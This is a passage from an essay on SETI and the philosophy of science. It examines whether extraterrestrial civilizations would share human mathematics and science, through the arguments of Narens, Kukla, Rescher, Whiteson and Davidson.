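SETI researchers have such a standard. *Life the Universe and SETI in a Nutshell* defines intelligence as "the ability to construct and operate large transmitters". Tarter and Miller explain in *Detecting Intelligence* that this kind of definition is used because astronomers can detect a transmitter. Jill Tarter, who directed research at the SETI Institute for many years, offers it as a practical definition, not an account of what minds are.

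The definition strengthens the argument by narrowing it to beings who understand electricity well enough to make a transmitter work.

Purcell's remarks about timing narrow the argument further. In 1960 wireless telegraphy was only about fifty years old, so a civilization slightly behind ours would have had no radio. Any civilization humans hear from is therefore likely to be ahead, perhaps far ahead. Purcell imagined a correspondent who had learned about the hydrogen line centuries ago and would still think of it when choosing a frequency. But a civilization that far ahead might have stopped using most of the concepts in a human textbook.

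The definition helps people who send messages less than people who listen for them, because a species could receive a message without having built anything. Whyte credits a reviewer of her paper with the example of a species that senses radio waves naturally, as humans see light. The sender would have no reason to assume that this species was also interested in number theory.

The Soviet astronomer Lev Gindilis described another constraint at the 1971 conference where Crick and McNeill disagreed about mathematics. In the speech that Whyte quotes, he compares interstellar communication to a game in which both players want the same result but neither knows the other's strategy. They share one thing that neither designed, the link between their antennas, which consists of interstellar space and any atmospheres in the way. Each side can work out which wavelengths are best by studying the link.

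The Earth's atmosphere, for example, lets through mainly visible light and radio waves between a few centimetres and several metres long, according to Purcell. The hydrogen line, at 21 centimetres, falls inside that radio range. Extraterrestrials under a similar atmosphere would find that it lets through similar wavelengths.

Gindilis claims only that the link determines how engineers should arrange their equipment, or at least which arrangements they should avoid. Two engineers could meet these requirements while holding quite different theories of what a radio wave is. His argument is therefore compatible with his remark about "nonintersecting systems of knowledge", since civilizations that agreed about very little might choose the same wavelengths because the others work badly.

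### What a builder has to know

In *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (1997), the cognitive scientist Louis Narens tries to identify which concepts technology requires. He considers civilizations that can exchange interstellar messages and place objects off their planet. He complains that the usual arguments for universal arithmetic amount to being unable to imagine anything else, so he describes an alternative.

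His example is a system of reasoning about the real numbers, which mark every point on a line. The system has addition, multiplication, "less than", 0 and 1, and its sentences refer to individual numbers, not to sets of them. It can express any particular sum. For instance, 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 1 + 1 + 1, and it follows that 2 × 3 = 6. But no formula in the system picks out all the whole numbers and nothing else.

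The proof relies on two older results. The logicians Alfred Tarski and J. C. C. McKinsey found a mechanical procedure that decides whether any sentence in this system is true. Work by Kurt Gödel and Raphael Robinson implies that no procedure can do the same for sentences about the whole numbers. If some formula in the system defined the whole numbers, Tarski and McKinsey's procedure would decide those sentences too, so no such formula exists.

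Someone who reasoned only in this way could do all the calculations an engineer needs and still have no general concept of a prime, because in the real numbers 7 is 2 × 3.5 and can be divided like any other number. Narens therefore advises SETI researchers to be wary of primes. He thinks humans get the idea of all the whole numbers by reflecting on how they could keep extending the expression 1 + 1 + 1, and he connects this with an ability to think about grammar that other species may lack.

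His example proves that calculation does not logically require the general concept, but it does not show that any creature could do the calculations needed to build a radio telescope without noticing that it can always add another 1. Narens grants that human minds take this step easily, and says that a good evolutionary argument for it would greatly reduce his suspicion.

He is more confident about geometry. In 1868 Hermann von Helmholtz argued that if bodies can move freely without changing shape, space must have the same curvature everywhere. That leaves only a few possible geometries, and simple further conditions leave only Euclid's. Sophus Lie later filled a gap in the proof, and Freudenthal, the inventor of Lincos, produced an especially elegant version. Anyone who assembles equipment has to move rigid parts, so Narens expects builders everywhere to have some equivalent of "rigid body",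 "motion" and "local space". McGinn's thinkers on a liquid planet might not need these concepts at home, but they probably would once they started launching things.

Narens's case for shared ideas of measurement starts from perception. A grey patch on a white wall looks the same grey when someone turns up the lights, because the eye responds to the ratio between the brightness of the patch and that of the wall. The extra light multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. Judging by ratios lets an animal recognise things in any light, so evolution should favour it on other planets too. The same reasoning applies to loudness, or to some intensity that humans cannot sense. According to Narens, beings that judge intensities this way already rely on a structure much like the algebra of real numbers, including multiplication, powers and logarithms.

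That last argument rests on what evolution would plausibly favour, and Narens calls it an intuitive theory. He also warns that human methods of inference may reflect human nature and culture. Still, he starts from what builders have to do, which gives him better reasons than a general appeal to the laws of nature. His results also go against the usual practice of message designers, who begin with whole numbers and primes and leave geometry and measurement for later.

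### Kukla's selection problem

In 2008 the philosopher André Kukla argued that step 4 would not follow even if step 3 were true and humans shared all their science with some distant civilization. Other critics of the argument rely on disputed views, such as the social constructivist view that societies help to make scientific facts. Kukla wanted an objection that did not depend on such views, so he granted the premises about science and the world.

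His objection, the selection problem, is that two strangers who share a science still don't know which part of it to talk about. Suppose both civilizations know everything in a chemistry handbook, and one sends the boiling points of forty liquids in its own units and order. The receivers know all forty boiling points, but nothing in the message indicates that the numbers are boiling points rather than the masses of stars or prices.

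Kukla considers four solutions and concludes that the problem is intractable.

The sender could keep to the fundamental laws of nature, which are few. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, shows that this still leaves many choices. In 1900 Max Planck built units from a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light, and said that these units would keep their meaning even for extraterrestrial and non-human cultures. Wright uses them to list frequencies at which someone might transmit. He starts with Planck's unit of energy and multiplies it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that appears in the physics of electricity and light. The thirteenth multiplication gives a wavelength of visible light, and the fifteenth gives a microwave frequency of about 26 gigahertz.

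But physicists write Planck's constant in two ways, which differ by a factor of 2π, and using the other one throughout would change every frequency on the list. Wright could also have used the charge of a quark instead of an electron's, or multiplied by a number other than 1/137. Two civilizations could therefore agree about every physical law and still tune to different frequencies, which is the sort of failure Kukla has in mind.

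Mathematics offers even more to choose from. SETI researchers often settle on the primes, because no known natural process produces them. Purcell passed on this suggestion, crediting the physicist Philip Morrison, but the printed lecture gives the list as 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 15, 17, which omits 2 and includes both 1 and 15 (3 × 5). A receiver might well suspect an intelligent sender anyway, because the primes only have to attract attention. They don't indicate what the rest of the message is about.

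Radio is a more promising topic, because both sides must have it. Building a radio involves metals, circuits, antennas and noise, so the sender would still have to choose among them. But radio has one advantage over any other subject, because the receivers have the signal itself and can measure it, as Freudenthal expects them to do with his dashes. This lets the sender refer to durations and wavelengths, but explaining chemistry or planets would require something else.

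Kukla's fourth solution relies on common conditions, since civilizations in similar surroundings might notice the same things. Purcell points out that the Milky Way looks about the same to neighbours 400 light-years away, a short distance compared with the size of the galaxy. But neighbours share countless conditions, and which ones they care about depends on their bodies and histories, so this solution doesn't avoid the differences that Sagan hoped to get round.

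Kukla also thinks the one-world, one-science argument is superfluous. For example, if two civilizations can settle on the Milky Way as a topic because both can see it, they can do so even if their theories of it disagree. Having the same theories will not help them if they cannot settle on any topic.

This is a fair argument about identifying a message's topic, but understanding the message takes more. Reddick could decode the physics in Busch's test message because she already knew it. If the message's physics had differed from hers, she might have guessed the subject but understood nothing about it.

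### Meeting places

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a problem much like Kukla's. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, and many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. He called such a choice a focal point, which the American Economic Association describes as a solution that somehow stands out as the natural answer. Schelling published the idea in 1960 and, as Wright notes, gave the hydrogen line as an interstellar example. Purcell made the same comparison that November, saying that the galaxy has only one Grand Central Station because the hydrogen line is at least a thousand times more prominent than any other radio frequency.

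SETI researchers even arrived separately at the idea of a focal point. *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017) mentions two later proposals for mutual searches, by Makovetskii and by Filippova and colleagues, who apparently did not know of Schelling's work.

Among humans, focal points depend heavily on local habits. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), Schelling said that many of his first respondents were Yale students in the 1950s. Most nearby colleges admitted only men or only women, so couples met in New York, and the trains all went to Grand Central. The later students he asked almost never chose the station. Wright describes an American television programme that staged the search in 2006. The teams found each other within hours, but at the Empire State Building and in Times Square, not at Grand Central.

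Extraterrestrials would not know places on Earth, so astronomers searching for their signals look to prominent features of the sky. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) describes a survey that points a radio telescope directly away from the Sun. Anyone living in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face at that time of year, and might choose that moment to transmit. By September 2026 the survey had covered about 12 per cent of its planned 87,660 positions. It had found 25 signals of interest at 10 positions, which the astronomers intend to observe again.

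For this to work, the senders must find planets by watching stars dim, think the Earth's distance from the Sun makes it promising, and expect humans to reason the same way. Gerrard and Sheikh acknowledge that the argument takes humankind as its model of a technological species. *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling* (2025) assumes less. It proposes that civilizations time and aim their signals by a conspicuous astronomical burst, which any of them could see with suitable instruments. They would still all have to think of the same procedure for using it.

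A wrong guess about frequencies matters little to astronomers, because a modern receiver can search billions of them at once. In response to his own doubts, Wright proposes looking for sets of regularly spaced frequencies, whatever the spacing, instead of guessing which constants the sender prefers.

A sender can likewise include a great many topics. Suppose, for illustration, that the receivers have a 2 per cent chance of recognising any one topic. If the chances are independent, the probability that they will recognise at least one topic out of a hundred is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The chances might be fairly close to independent for civilizations with the same science, since a reader who did not understand the boiling points could still recognise a list of planets. The selection problem therefore looks tractable, though solving it would require a message with many topics.

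The calculation fails if the receivers lack the concepts the sender used to write the message. They might then miss all hundred topics for the same reason, and adding another hundred would not help. Step 3 therefore matters more to the sender than step 4.

### Shared things and shared concepts

Step 1 alone gives distant civilizations a shared subject matter. Hydrogen emits at the same frequency for everyone, and anyone with a transmitter has had to deal with radio waves. Shared concepts require a strong form of step 3, on which beings that deal successfully with the same things must also sort and describe them in the same way, and Rescher denies this.

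Narens uses Euclid's geometry to show how much the two can differ. Schoolchildren learn it in terms of points, lines, circles and angles. In 1908 the mathematician Mario Pieri rebuilt it from a single relation, which holds when three points are the corners of an isosceles triangle. Tarski later rebuilt it from solid bodies, using only the ideas of a ball and of one body containing another.

Narens uses a test that Felix Klein proposed in 1872 to decide whether two such systems describe the same geometry. Mathematicians list the movements that leave each system's basic relations unchanged, such as turning everything about a point. The geometry is the same if the movements combine in the same way in both systems. An extraterrestrial geometry could match ours on this test, and its users could build machines as well as we do. But Narens reports that a match does not guarantee that either side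 could define the other's concepts in its own terms, even with very powerful logic.

He suggests looking for common concepts in the movements. If a builder holds one point of a rigid body still and turns the body in every possible way, any other point traces out a sphere. Someone who had never seen a ball could get the concept of a sphere by handling parts. To show that "mass" or "electric field" is also shared, a defender of step 3 would need a similar derivation, starting from something that everyone who builds a transmitter has to do.

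## Rescher's case that alien science would be different

Rescher accepts that nature has the same laws everywhere, but denies that everyone who studies it must end up with the same science. He made this argument in his 1984 essay *Extraterrestrial Science* and again in *The Realm of Facts* (Rescher, 2020).

Rescher defines science by its purposes. Alien beings have a science if they inquire into nature in order to explain, predict and control it, whatever theories they arrive at. He doesn't require their theories to resemble ours, because our own ancestors would fail that test. The speculations of the earliest Greek philosophers look very little like modern science, and today's physics does not look much like Newton's.

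This functional definition leaves open whether alien science would resemble ours. If having a science meant having theories like ours, every alien science would match ours by definition. Rescher can instead ask how closely an inquiry with the same aims would have to resemble ours in content, and he thinks it might hardly resemble ours at all.

### Formulation, orientation and concepts

Aliens might formulate their science in a different mathematics. Rescher imagines jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects. Their arithmetic might be purely comparative, so they could judge one current stronger than another without assigning a number to either. Their geometry might deal mainly with structure, such as what connects to what, and hardly at all with size or shape.

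At least one physical theory can be written without numbers. The philosopher Hartry Field built a version of Newton's theory of gravity that uses only relations, such as one distance being greater than another. The physicist Daniel Whiteson described it on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape and admitted that it is neither beautiful nor very useful. Field also proved that anyone can attach numbers to his relations and recover the usual theory. His version therefore predicts the same orbits as Newton's, so a science can be written very differently and still have the same content.

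Aliens might also differ in orientation, meaning what they find worth studying. Humans took up astronomy because they live on the surface of a planet, have eyes, and depend on crops that follow the seasons. Rescher suggests that a society of porpoises might have no crystallography but a very sophisticated hydrodynamics, and that mole-like creatures might never think of optics. Beings who never encountered a lodestone or a thunderstorm might have no reason to think about electromagnetism.

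Most of these examples only describe gaps in knowledge. Humans study hydrodynamics too, because they build ships and pipes. A porpoise's hydrodynamics might go far beyond ours, but a human engineer would have some idea of what it was about.

Different concepts would cause more trouble. Rescher contrasts Galen, who attributed illness to an imbalance of the body's fluids, or humours, with Louis Pasteur, who attributed it to bacteria. Galen had no beliefs about bacteria, not even mistaken ones. Rescher thinks the most important differences between conceptual schemes are of this kind, where one includes something the other does not envisage. He compares alien science to our own future science, whose questions we cannot even predict because they will arise from answers nobody has found yet.

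Rescher concludes that an alien science would probably strike us as gibberish until we had learned it from the ground up. He thinks teaching it to us would be very difficult but perhaps possible, while explaining it to us would almost certainly fail, because an explanation has to use concepts the listener already has. Pasteur, for example, could not have explained anthrax to Galen by naming the humour it disturbed. He would have had to put Galen in front of a microscope and show him which animals fell ill after an injection, until Galen could use the new concept himself.

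Rescher therefore denies that we would share concepts or questions with aliens, but he allows that we might be able to learn some of theirs. Learning does not always require translation, since children learn a first language without translating it from another. Rescher's claim is weaker than the one the philosopher Donald Davidson attacked, that there could be a conceptual scheme nobody could translate into ours.

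### What nature supplies and what the inquirer supplies

Rescher expects such differences because he holds what he calls an interactionist model of science. He compares inquiry to a chemical reaction, in which nature is one ingredient and the inquirers are the other. The inquirers' biology gives them their senses, their culture affects what interests them, and their environment affects what they find useful. If any of these changes, we should expect a different science, even though nature is the same. He adds that nobody can separate what nature contributed from what the inquirers did.

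Rescher gives two kinds of example, and they support different conclusions. A botanist, a painter and a woodcarver will each describe the same piece of driftwood differently, but all three can be right, and they would have little trouble understanding one another. This shows that interests affect what people study, which almost nobody disputes. Only the Sun example shows people disagreeing about what a thing is. People have taken the Sun for a god, then for a mass of fire, and now for a thermonuclear reactor. These descriptions conflict, and people gave up the older ones partly because the newer ones explained more, so what the Sun is actually like seems to have had some influence on which description survived.

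### Is the problem the same for everyone?

Rescher argues that aliens do not share our scientific problem, because they live in a different environment and come to it with different resources. He is answering an argument that he admits is tempting. It holds that common problems force common solutions, and that aliens must cope intellectually with the same world as we do, so our science, which is our solution, is probably theirs too. Rescher replies that to assume aliens face our problem is to assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

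Rescher accepts that nature is uniform, but says this guarantees only that the same question will get the same answer, not that another civilization will ask it, or ask it at the same stage. Since the answer to one question suggests the next, two civilizations that began with different questions could develop increasingly different sciences.

Rescher says we must presume that the aliens' situation is substantially different from ours, but he has no more evidence about it than his opponents have. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum told Quanta Magazine (2021) that the laws of physics and biomechanics limit how animals can move, and that he expects the same limits everywhere in the universe. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argues that all problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) starts from aliens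 with different senses, minds and languages, as Rescher does, but reaches the opposite conclusion, that anything we would recognise as physics must share certain structural features with ours.

Kershenbaum's point does little to show that aliens would share our science, because a bird can solve the problem of flight without knowing any aerodynamics. But beings who build radio transmitters have more in common with us than flying animals do. They must have learned, for example, which materials conduct electricity, and by Rescher's own principle they got the same answers we did. His argument is therefore weakest for the civilizations that SETI researchers hope to hear from. He could still reply that hardly any such civilizations exist, and he offers an estimate to support this.

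### Counting the civilizations

Rescher starts with 10¹¹ galaxies in the observable universe and 10¹¹ star systems in each, or 10²² systems in all. He then multiplies by the fraction he thinks will pass each stage. He takes most of the astronomical figures from scientists and presents the rest as rough guesses.

| Stage | Fraction that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Suitably large and stable planets, about one per system in the temperate zone | 1/10 | 10²¹ |
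| Surface chemistry that could support life | 1/10 | 10²⁰ |
| Life | 1/100 | 10¹⁸ |
| Complex life with something like a nervous system | 1/100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Intelligent, sociable beings | 1/100 | 10¹⁴ |
| Technology handed down the generations | 1/100 | 10¹² |
| Large organised societies | 1/10 | 10¹¹ |
| Institutions that build up factual knowledge | 1/10 | 10¹⁰ |
| Technology that keeps developing | 1/100 | 10⁸ |
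| A theoretical science | 1/10 | 10⁷ |
| Technology guided by that science | 1/1,000 | 10⁴ |
| A science close enough to ours to compare | 1/10,000 | 1 |

So there would be 100 trillion planets with intelligent life, ten million civilizations with a science of some kind, and about one with a science like ours. Rescher concludes that we might well be the only civilization with such a science.

The two astronomical stages reduce the total by a factor of only 100, compared with a factor of a million for the three biological stages, ten million for the five social stages, and another ten million for the last two stages. The last fraction, 1 in 10,000, is the smallest and the only one that depends on the idea that sciences differ in content. Rescher chose it because he had already argued that they differ enormously, so the estimate cannot count as further evidence that they do.

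Suppose instead that sciences converge completely, so that the last fraction is 1. Rescher's other figures would then leave 10,000 civilizations with our sort of science, or one for every ten million galaxies, and we would still have nobody to talk to. Now suppose that he is right about the last fraction but too pessimistic about the earlier figures. He mentions an estimate by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan of roughly 100,000 scientifically sophisticated civilizations in our galaxy. If one in 10,000 of those had a science like ours, there would be about ten in the Milky Way. Whether we have anyone to talk to therefore depends much more on biology and society than on whether science converges.

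Raising any one of the fractions tenfold raises the final number from 1 to 10. Rescher says that his general conclusion is not very sensitive to the exact figures, but the chance that we are alone is. If what happens on each planet is independent of the others, and we expect about one other civilization like ours, the chance that there is none is about 37 per cent. If we expect ten, it is about 1 in 22,000. The estimate is much more robust as a prediction about contact, because ten civilizations spread over 100 billion galaxies would still be far too distant for a conversation.

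Even estimates of the number of planets differ by a factor of 100,000. Centauri Dreams (2010) estimates that the visible universe has 10¹⁸ habitable worlds, while Centauri Dreams' *One Hundred Billion Trillion Habitable Planets* (2009) reports the astronomer Alan Boss's suggestion that there might be 10²³ Earth-like planets. With Rescher's other fractions unchanged, the final number could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1,000.

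Rescher's calculation requires the chance that a planet ever produces a science, but he bases his low social figures on how rarely individual civilizations have done so. He points out that, of the many civilizations on Earth, only the Mediterranean and European one developed natural science in its modern form. A planet may have many civilizations, though, and if each of a hundred had an independent 1 per cent chance, at least one would succeed on 63 per cent of planets. Whiteson and Warner also doubt that any one civilization deserves the credit. They describe modern science as a braid of traditions, including the optics of Ibn al-Haytham and the infinite series that mathematicians in Kerala worked out centuries before Newton.

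The other problem is that the fractions may depend on one another. Skeptic's *Family Resemblance* argues that if only a few kinds of environment can produce intelligence, then evolution must keep solving similar problems under similar constraints. If so, the rarer intelligent life is, the more alike its circumstances will tend to be. Rescher takes intelligent life to be very rare, but he also assumes that the few intelligent species live in such different circumstances that hardly any would develop our kind of science. He could be right about both, but the first gives some reason to doubt the second.

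### What it would take to be more advanced

Purcell, in his 1960 lecture, expected any civilization we heard from to be ahead of us, but Rescher doubts that "ahead" would usually mean anything. He says an alien science could be more advanced than ours only if the aliens were doing roughly the same sort of thing as us, in roughly the same way, and doing it significantly better. An expert pianist can be more advanced than a beginner because both play the piano, but it makes little sense to ask whether Chinese cookery is more advanced than Roman cookery. Rescher thinks most pairs of sciences would be like the two cuisines. He compares the development of science to a railway network with many distant destinations, where one train can be ahead of another only if they are on the same line.

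Rescher rejects several easier tests. Successful predictions would not be enough, because they might come from precognition. Technological wonders would not be enough either, since bees can do things that we cannot. Nor would processing more information than we do, since whales may do that without having any science. Winning a war would prove nothing, because the Mongols overran civilizations that were not inferior to their own.

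These cases show that power and science do not always go together, but Rescher's own definition of science allows more comparison than he admits. He says that science aims to explain, predict and control, and we can compare two civilizations' predictions without comparing their concepts. Babylonian and Maya astronomers thought about eclipses differently, yet anyone can check which of them forecast more eclipses correctly. If visitors could reliably predict everything we can, and earthquakes as well, even in situations new to them, it would be odd to deny that they were ahead of us at prediction. Cookery is a poor comparison because cooks in different traditions often aim for different tastes.

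Rescher has a stronger case when each side can do things the other can't. If the porpoises predicted currents and we predicted eclipses, it wouldn't be obvious who was ahead overall.

### Are his examples too old?

Many of Rescher's historical examples come from sciences that were not yet very successful. He cites the medicine of ancient Greece and India, the speculations of the first Greek philosophers, and the belief that the Sun is a god. The one-world, one-science argument is about successful inquirers. Its defenders can reply that people disagree most when they know least, and that doctors in Greece and India now recognize the same bacteria.

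Rescher could reply that this agreement resulted from contact. Medical schools in both countries teach from the same tradition, so their agreement is no evidence that separate traditions would converge. He could also point to a mature science that changed its concepts, as physics has since Newton. This is a reasonable defence, but engineers still use Newton's equations to send spacecraft to other planets. Physicists replaced Newton's concepts but kept most of his predictions, so the old and new theories still have much in common.

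Rescher needs a pair of mature, equally successful sciences that use unrelated concepts. In the 1920s, physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, one based on waves and the other on tables of numbers called matrices. These once looked like a possible case, but they turned out to be equivalent. In the 2026 article *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, Whiteson discusses the view that any successful rival to our theories would also turn out to be the same theory in a different form. He answers that humans may agree because they have all followed the same mainstream ideas, and that a rival we cannot imagine might be obvious to aliens. That is possible, but the fact that we might be unable to imagine a rival is not evidence that one exists.

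### Do instruments free us from our senses?

Rescher describes human science as the work of a creature that gets its most important information through sight. But scientists have spent centuries studying things that nobody can see. Humans cannot sense radio waves, yet astronomers have used them to map the gas in the Milky Way. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel discovered infrared light when a thermometer he had put just beyond the red end of a spectrum warmed up. Mole-like physicists might work in the other direction, starting from warmth and discovering visible light.

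Rescher partly allows for this, since he says only that aliens would have to rely on their natural senses at first. He could add that the starting point affects which instruments people think of building. This explains why two sciences might develop in a different order, but it gives less reason to think they would stay different, because instruments keep detecting things their makers were not looking for.

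On Mindscape, Whiteson offers a better defence, arguing that senses influence which answers seem natural as well as which parts of the world we notice. Astronomers recolour infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope so that human eyes can see them. Whiteson thinks we do something similar with ideas when we describe light as partly like a wave and partly like a particle. We use those terms because waves and particles are familiar, although light is really neither. A creature tiny enough to deal with single photons might find quantum mechanics easy. Inquirers stop asking questions when an answer makes sense to them, so beings with different intuitions might stop at different answers.

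However, human physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it worked, even though they found it deeply unnatural. Intuition evidently did not stop them from reaching the theory, even if it still affects how they talk about it. So the appeal to instruments seems to be a fairly good reply to Rescher about what a species can discover, but a weaker one about what it will count as an explanation.

Alien senses may also be limited in how exotic they can be. Neutrinos are particles that pour out of the Sun and pass through almost everything, and Whiteson reckons a creature would need eyes the size of Jupiter to see them. Sensing dark matter, which seems to act on other things only through gravity, would hardly help an animal survive. Carroll concludes that most aliens will probably have to deal with electricity, magnetism and atoms, much as we do.

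### What Whiteson and Warner add

In 2025 Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner published *Do Aliens Speak Physics?*, a popular book that covers much of the same ground. It contains an extended version of the Drake equation, Frank Drake's formula for the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we might hear from. According to The Planetary Society's *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), an interview with both of them, they multiply that number by four more fractions:

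- the fraction of civilizations that do science based on experiments
- the fraction with which we could establish mutual understanding
- the likelihood that they ask similar questions
- the likelihood that their answers resemble ours.

Rescher's last fraction, the 1 in 10,000 for a science comparable to ours, covers most of what Whiteson and Warner put into their last two fractions. Separating them is an improvement because each can fail independently. Whiteson told Mindscape that he once showed some graduate students at his university the plaque NASA sent on the Pioneer probes, and that after an hour they were nowhere close to deciphering it. The students were the same species as the plaque's designers and shared much of their science, so the failure was purely one of communication.

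Whiteson and Warner also take more seriously the possibility of advanced technology without science. Blacksmiths made excellent swords for centuries without knowing what was happening inside the metal. In *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?*, a review of their book, Johnston (2025) suggests that alien visitors might come from a planet of blacksmiths. They would have one of Rescher's three aims, control over nature, but might have little interest in explaining it.

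If that could happen, a transmitter or a spaceship would not prove that its builders knew any physics. Whiteson imagines gas-filled creatures that learn to steer through a thick atmosphere by instinct, as birds do. Later they skim along the top of it, and then travel around their solar system. Their star has a black hole companion, and after a million years of flying around it they develop a feeling for curved space. Eventually they find out how to tear space open and arrive at Earth, unable to explain how they did it.

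The weak point is the last step, which Whiteson skips over with "dot, dot, dot". A blacksmith can improve a sword by trial and error because he can make many swords and see which ones break. It is much harder to see how anyone could stumble on a way to tear space, since most attempts would do nothing and give no hint of what to change. Carroll finds it hard to imagine reaching the Moon without some theory of gravity, though he can just about imagine someone building a computer by playing around with electricity. A simple radio transmitter may be more like the computer than the Moon rocket. If so, the blacksmith example is a real problem for the idea that anyone who can send us a signal must share our physics.

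Whiteson and Warner think the most important question is whether aliens want to understand nature at all. They do not claim to know whether that desire is a basic feature of intelligence or peculiar to humans. Whiteson told Gizmodo that one of the worst outcomes would be finding that nobody else does science the way we do, which Rescher thinks is quite likely.

Whiteson's 2026 article *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* sharpens the disagreement by separating a leap made by Newton from one made by Sagan. Newton claimed that the laws we find on Earth hold everywhere, and there is now good evidence for this. For example, physicists have checked that the second law of thermodynamics holds when black holes merge more than a billion light-years away. Sagan claimed that because the laws hold everywhere, everyone must discover them. Observations of distant galaxies can't support this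 claim, because they show how matter behaves, not what the galaxies' inhabitants think about it. Rescher had already made the same distinction, but the new evidence makes it clearer that Newton's leap is much better supported than Sagan's.

Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, goes further than Rescher and proposes that physics could be a collection of useful frameworks with no single definitive description behind them. Rescher believes that a perfected science would describe the world as it really is, although nobody will ever have one. If Whiteson's proposal is right, two civilizations could keep improving their physics forever without coming any closer to agreement.

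On Mindscape, Carroll gives a reason to doubt that there are many such frameworks. A planet contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, yet an astronomer can predict its orbit from little more than the position and motion of its centre of mass. Most other ways of summarising so many atoms would not give workable equations, so Carroll suspects that aliens would find many of the same patterns as we have. Whiteson objects that even "planet" is a human category, since astronomers argue about its definition and the solar system is full of objects of every size. But the centre-of-mass shortcut works equally well for a dwarf planet or a boulder, so aliens with no word for "planet" would still find it useful. Whiteson says that he wrote the book to test his own biases, by making the best case he could against what physicists tend to believe, and that it doesn't argue for his own view.

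## Whether a science could be beyond translation

Rescher thinks an alien science would strike us as gibberish until we had learned it from the ground up, yet he still calls it a science. How strange could an activity be before observers had no reason to call it science? If creatures on another planet spent their days arranging pebbles on a beach, they might be calculating the tides or only enjoying themselves. Observers could find out only by working out what some of the arrangements were for. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) uses a similar point about language to argue that nobody can make sense of a system of concepts wholly untranslatable into ours.

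### Davidson's argument

His target is conceptual relativism, the doctrine that what counts as real depends on one's conceptual scheme. He noticed that relativists describe even the most foreign schemes in ordinary words. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, thought the metaphysics of the Hopi language so alien that nobody could "calibrate" Hopi with English, but he used English to tell his readers what Hopi sentences meant.

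Davidson begins by treating a conceptual scheme as a set of languages that can be translated into one another, because speakers of such languages, like English and French, can share a scheme. Two people then have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails, completely or in part.

He first considers complete failure of translation. A quick argument is that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is equally evidence that the activity isn't speech. He thinks this is true, but he doesn't want to settle the question by defining a language as something we can translate. So he looks for another way to recognise a language that we couldn't translate.

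One argument that a language could be beyond our translation proceeds by stages. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though Plutonian can't be translated into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

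Another idea is that a language is whatever organises the world, or our experience of it. He compares this to organising a closet, which means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Someone asked to leave those alone and organise the closet itself would be baffled. Likewise, a language can only organise a world that contains separate things. To say that Plutonian sorts those things differently from English, we would already have to know which things Plutonian speakers were talking about.

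If a language is whatever fits the evidence, an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable", because a theory that fits all possible evidence is true. Davidson thinks this description is empty, and he draws his reason from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski held that an adequate account of truth for a language must yield a statement like this for each of its sentences: "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the quoted sentence. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation.

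That step is open to doubt. Tarski's test shows what an English speaker needs in order to define truth for French. It doesn't follow that French sentences would stop being true if every translator died, or that we couldn't understand the suggestion that some untranslated book was mostly right.

### Why interpreters have to be charitable

Davidson's other main argument is about how interpretation works. In his example, you and a friend watch a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have mistaken the boat, or he may use "yawl" differently from you. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently.

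With a complete stranger, every sentence poses this problem. We can't tell what the stranger's words mean without knowing what he believes, and we can't find out what he believes in any detail without understanding his words. To interpret him, we have to assume that he is right about most things and match the sentences he accepts with the circumstances in which he accepts them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Reddick relied on it when she decoded Busch's message, because she could read a sign as "equals" only by assuming that the statements containing it were true.

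An interpreter who succeeds will therefore find that the alien agrees with her about a great deal. If she fails completely, she has no grounds for saying that the alien has a language, or beliefs complex enough to form a theory. So she could never have evidence of a wholly alien science.

Davidson's argument gives the message designers very little support, though it may seem to favor them. He says that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their all being the same either. His argument also doesn't show that an interpreter will succeed, and the agreement it requires could consist mostly of everyday beliefs. A Babylonian scribe and a modern astronomer could agree on thousands of things, such as that the Moon rises, that barley grows and that six is more than five, without sharing any theory of why eclipses happen.

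Davidson's argument also infers what could exist from what an interpreter could establish. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, describes it as an argument about whether anyone could verify that an alternative scheme exists. Such a scheme might exist even if nobody could verify it. Davidson would reply that we haven't said what we are supposing until we can say what would count as evidence for a wholly alien scheme.

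People can recognise writing before they can translate it. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but scholars are sure that it is writing. They know its numerals, and they take one group of signs to mean "total" because it often appears next to the sum of the other figures on a tablet. This partly supports Davidson, since scholars start from a part they can interpret. But that part is small, and they are confident about the rest largely because the people who wrote it were human, a reason we would not have with pebbles on a distant beach.

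### Rescher's reply

Rescher answered in a 1980 essay, "Conceptual Schemes". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he thinks that people with a new scheme say altogether different things, and he objects to the idea that they acquire it when they begin to accept sentences they used to reject. For example, the sentence "Bacteria cause anthrax" was true for Pasteur but neither true nor false for Galen. Rescher therefore suggests a logic with a third value, "indeterminate", for sentences that are asserted in one scheme but cannot even be considered in another.

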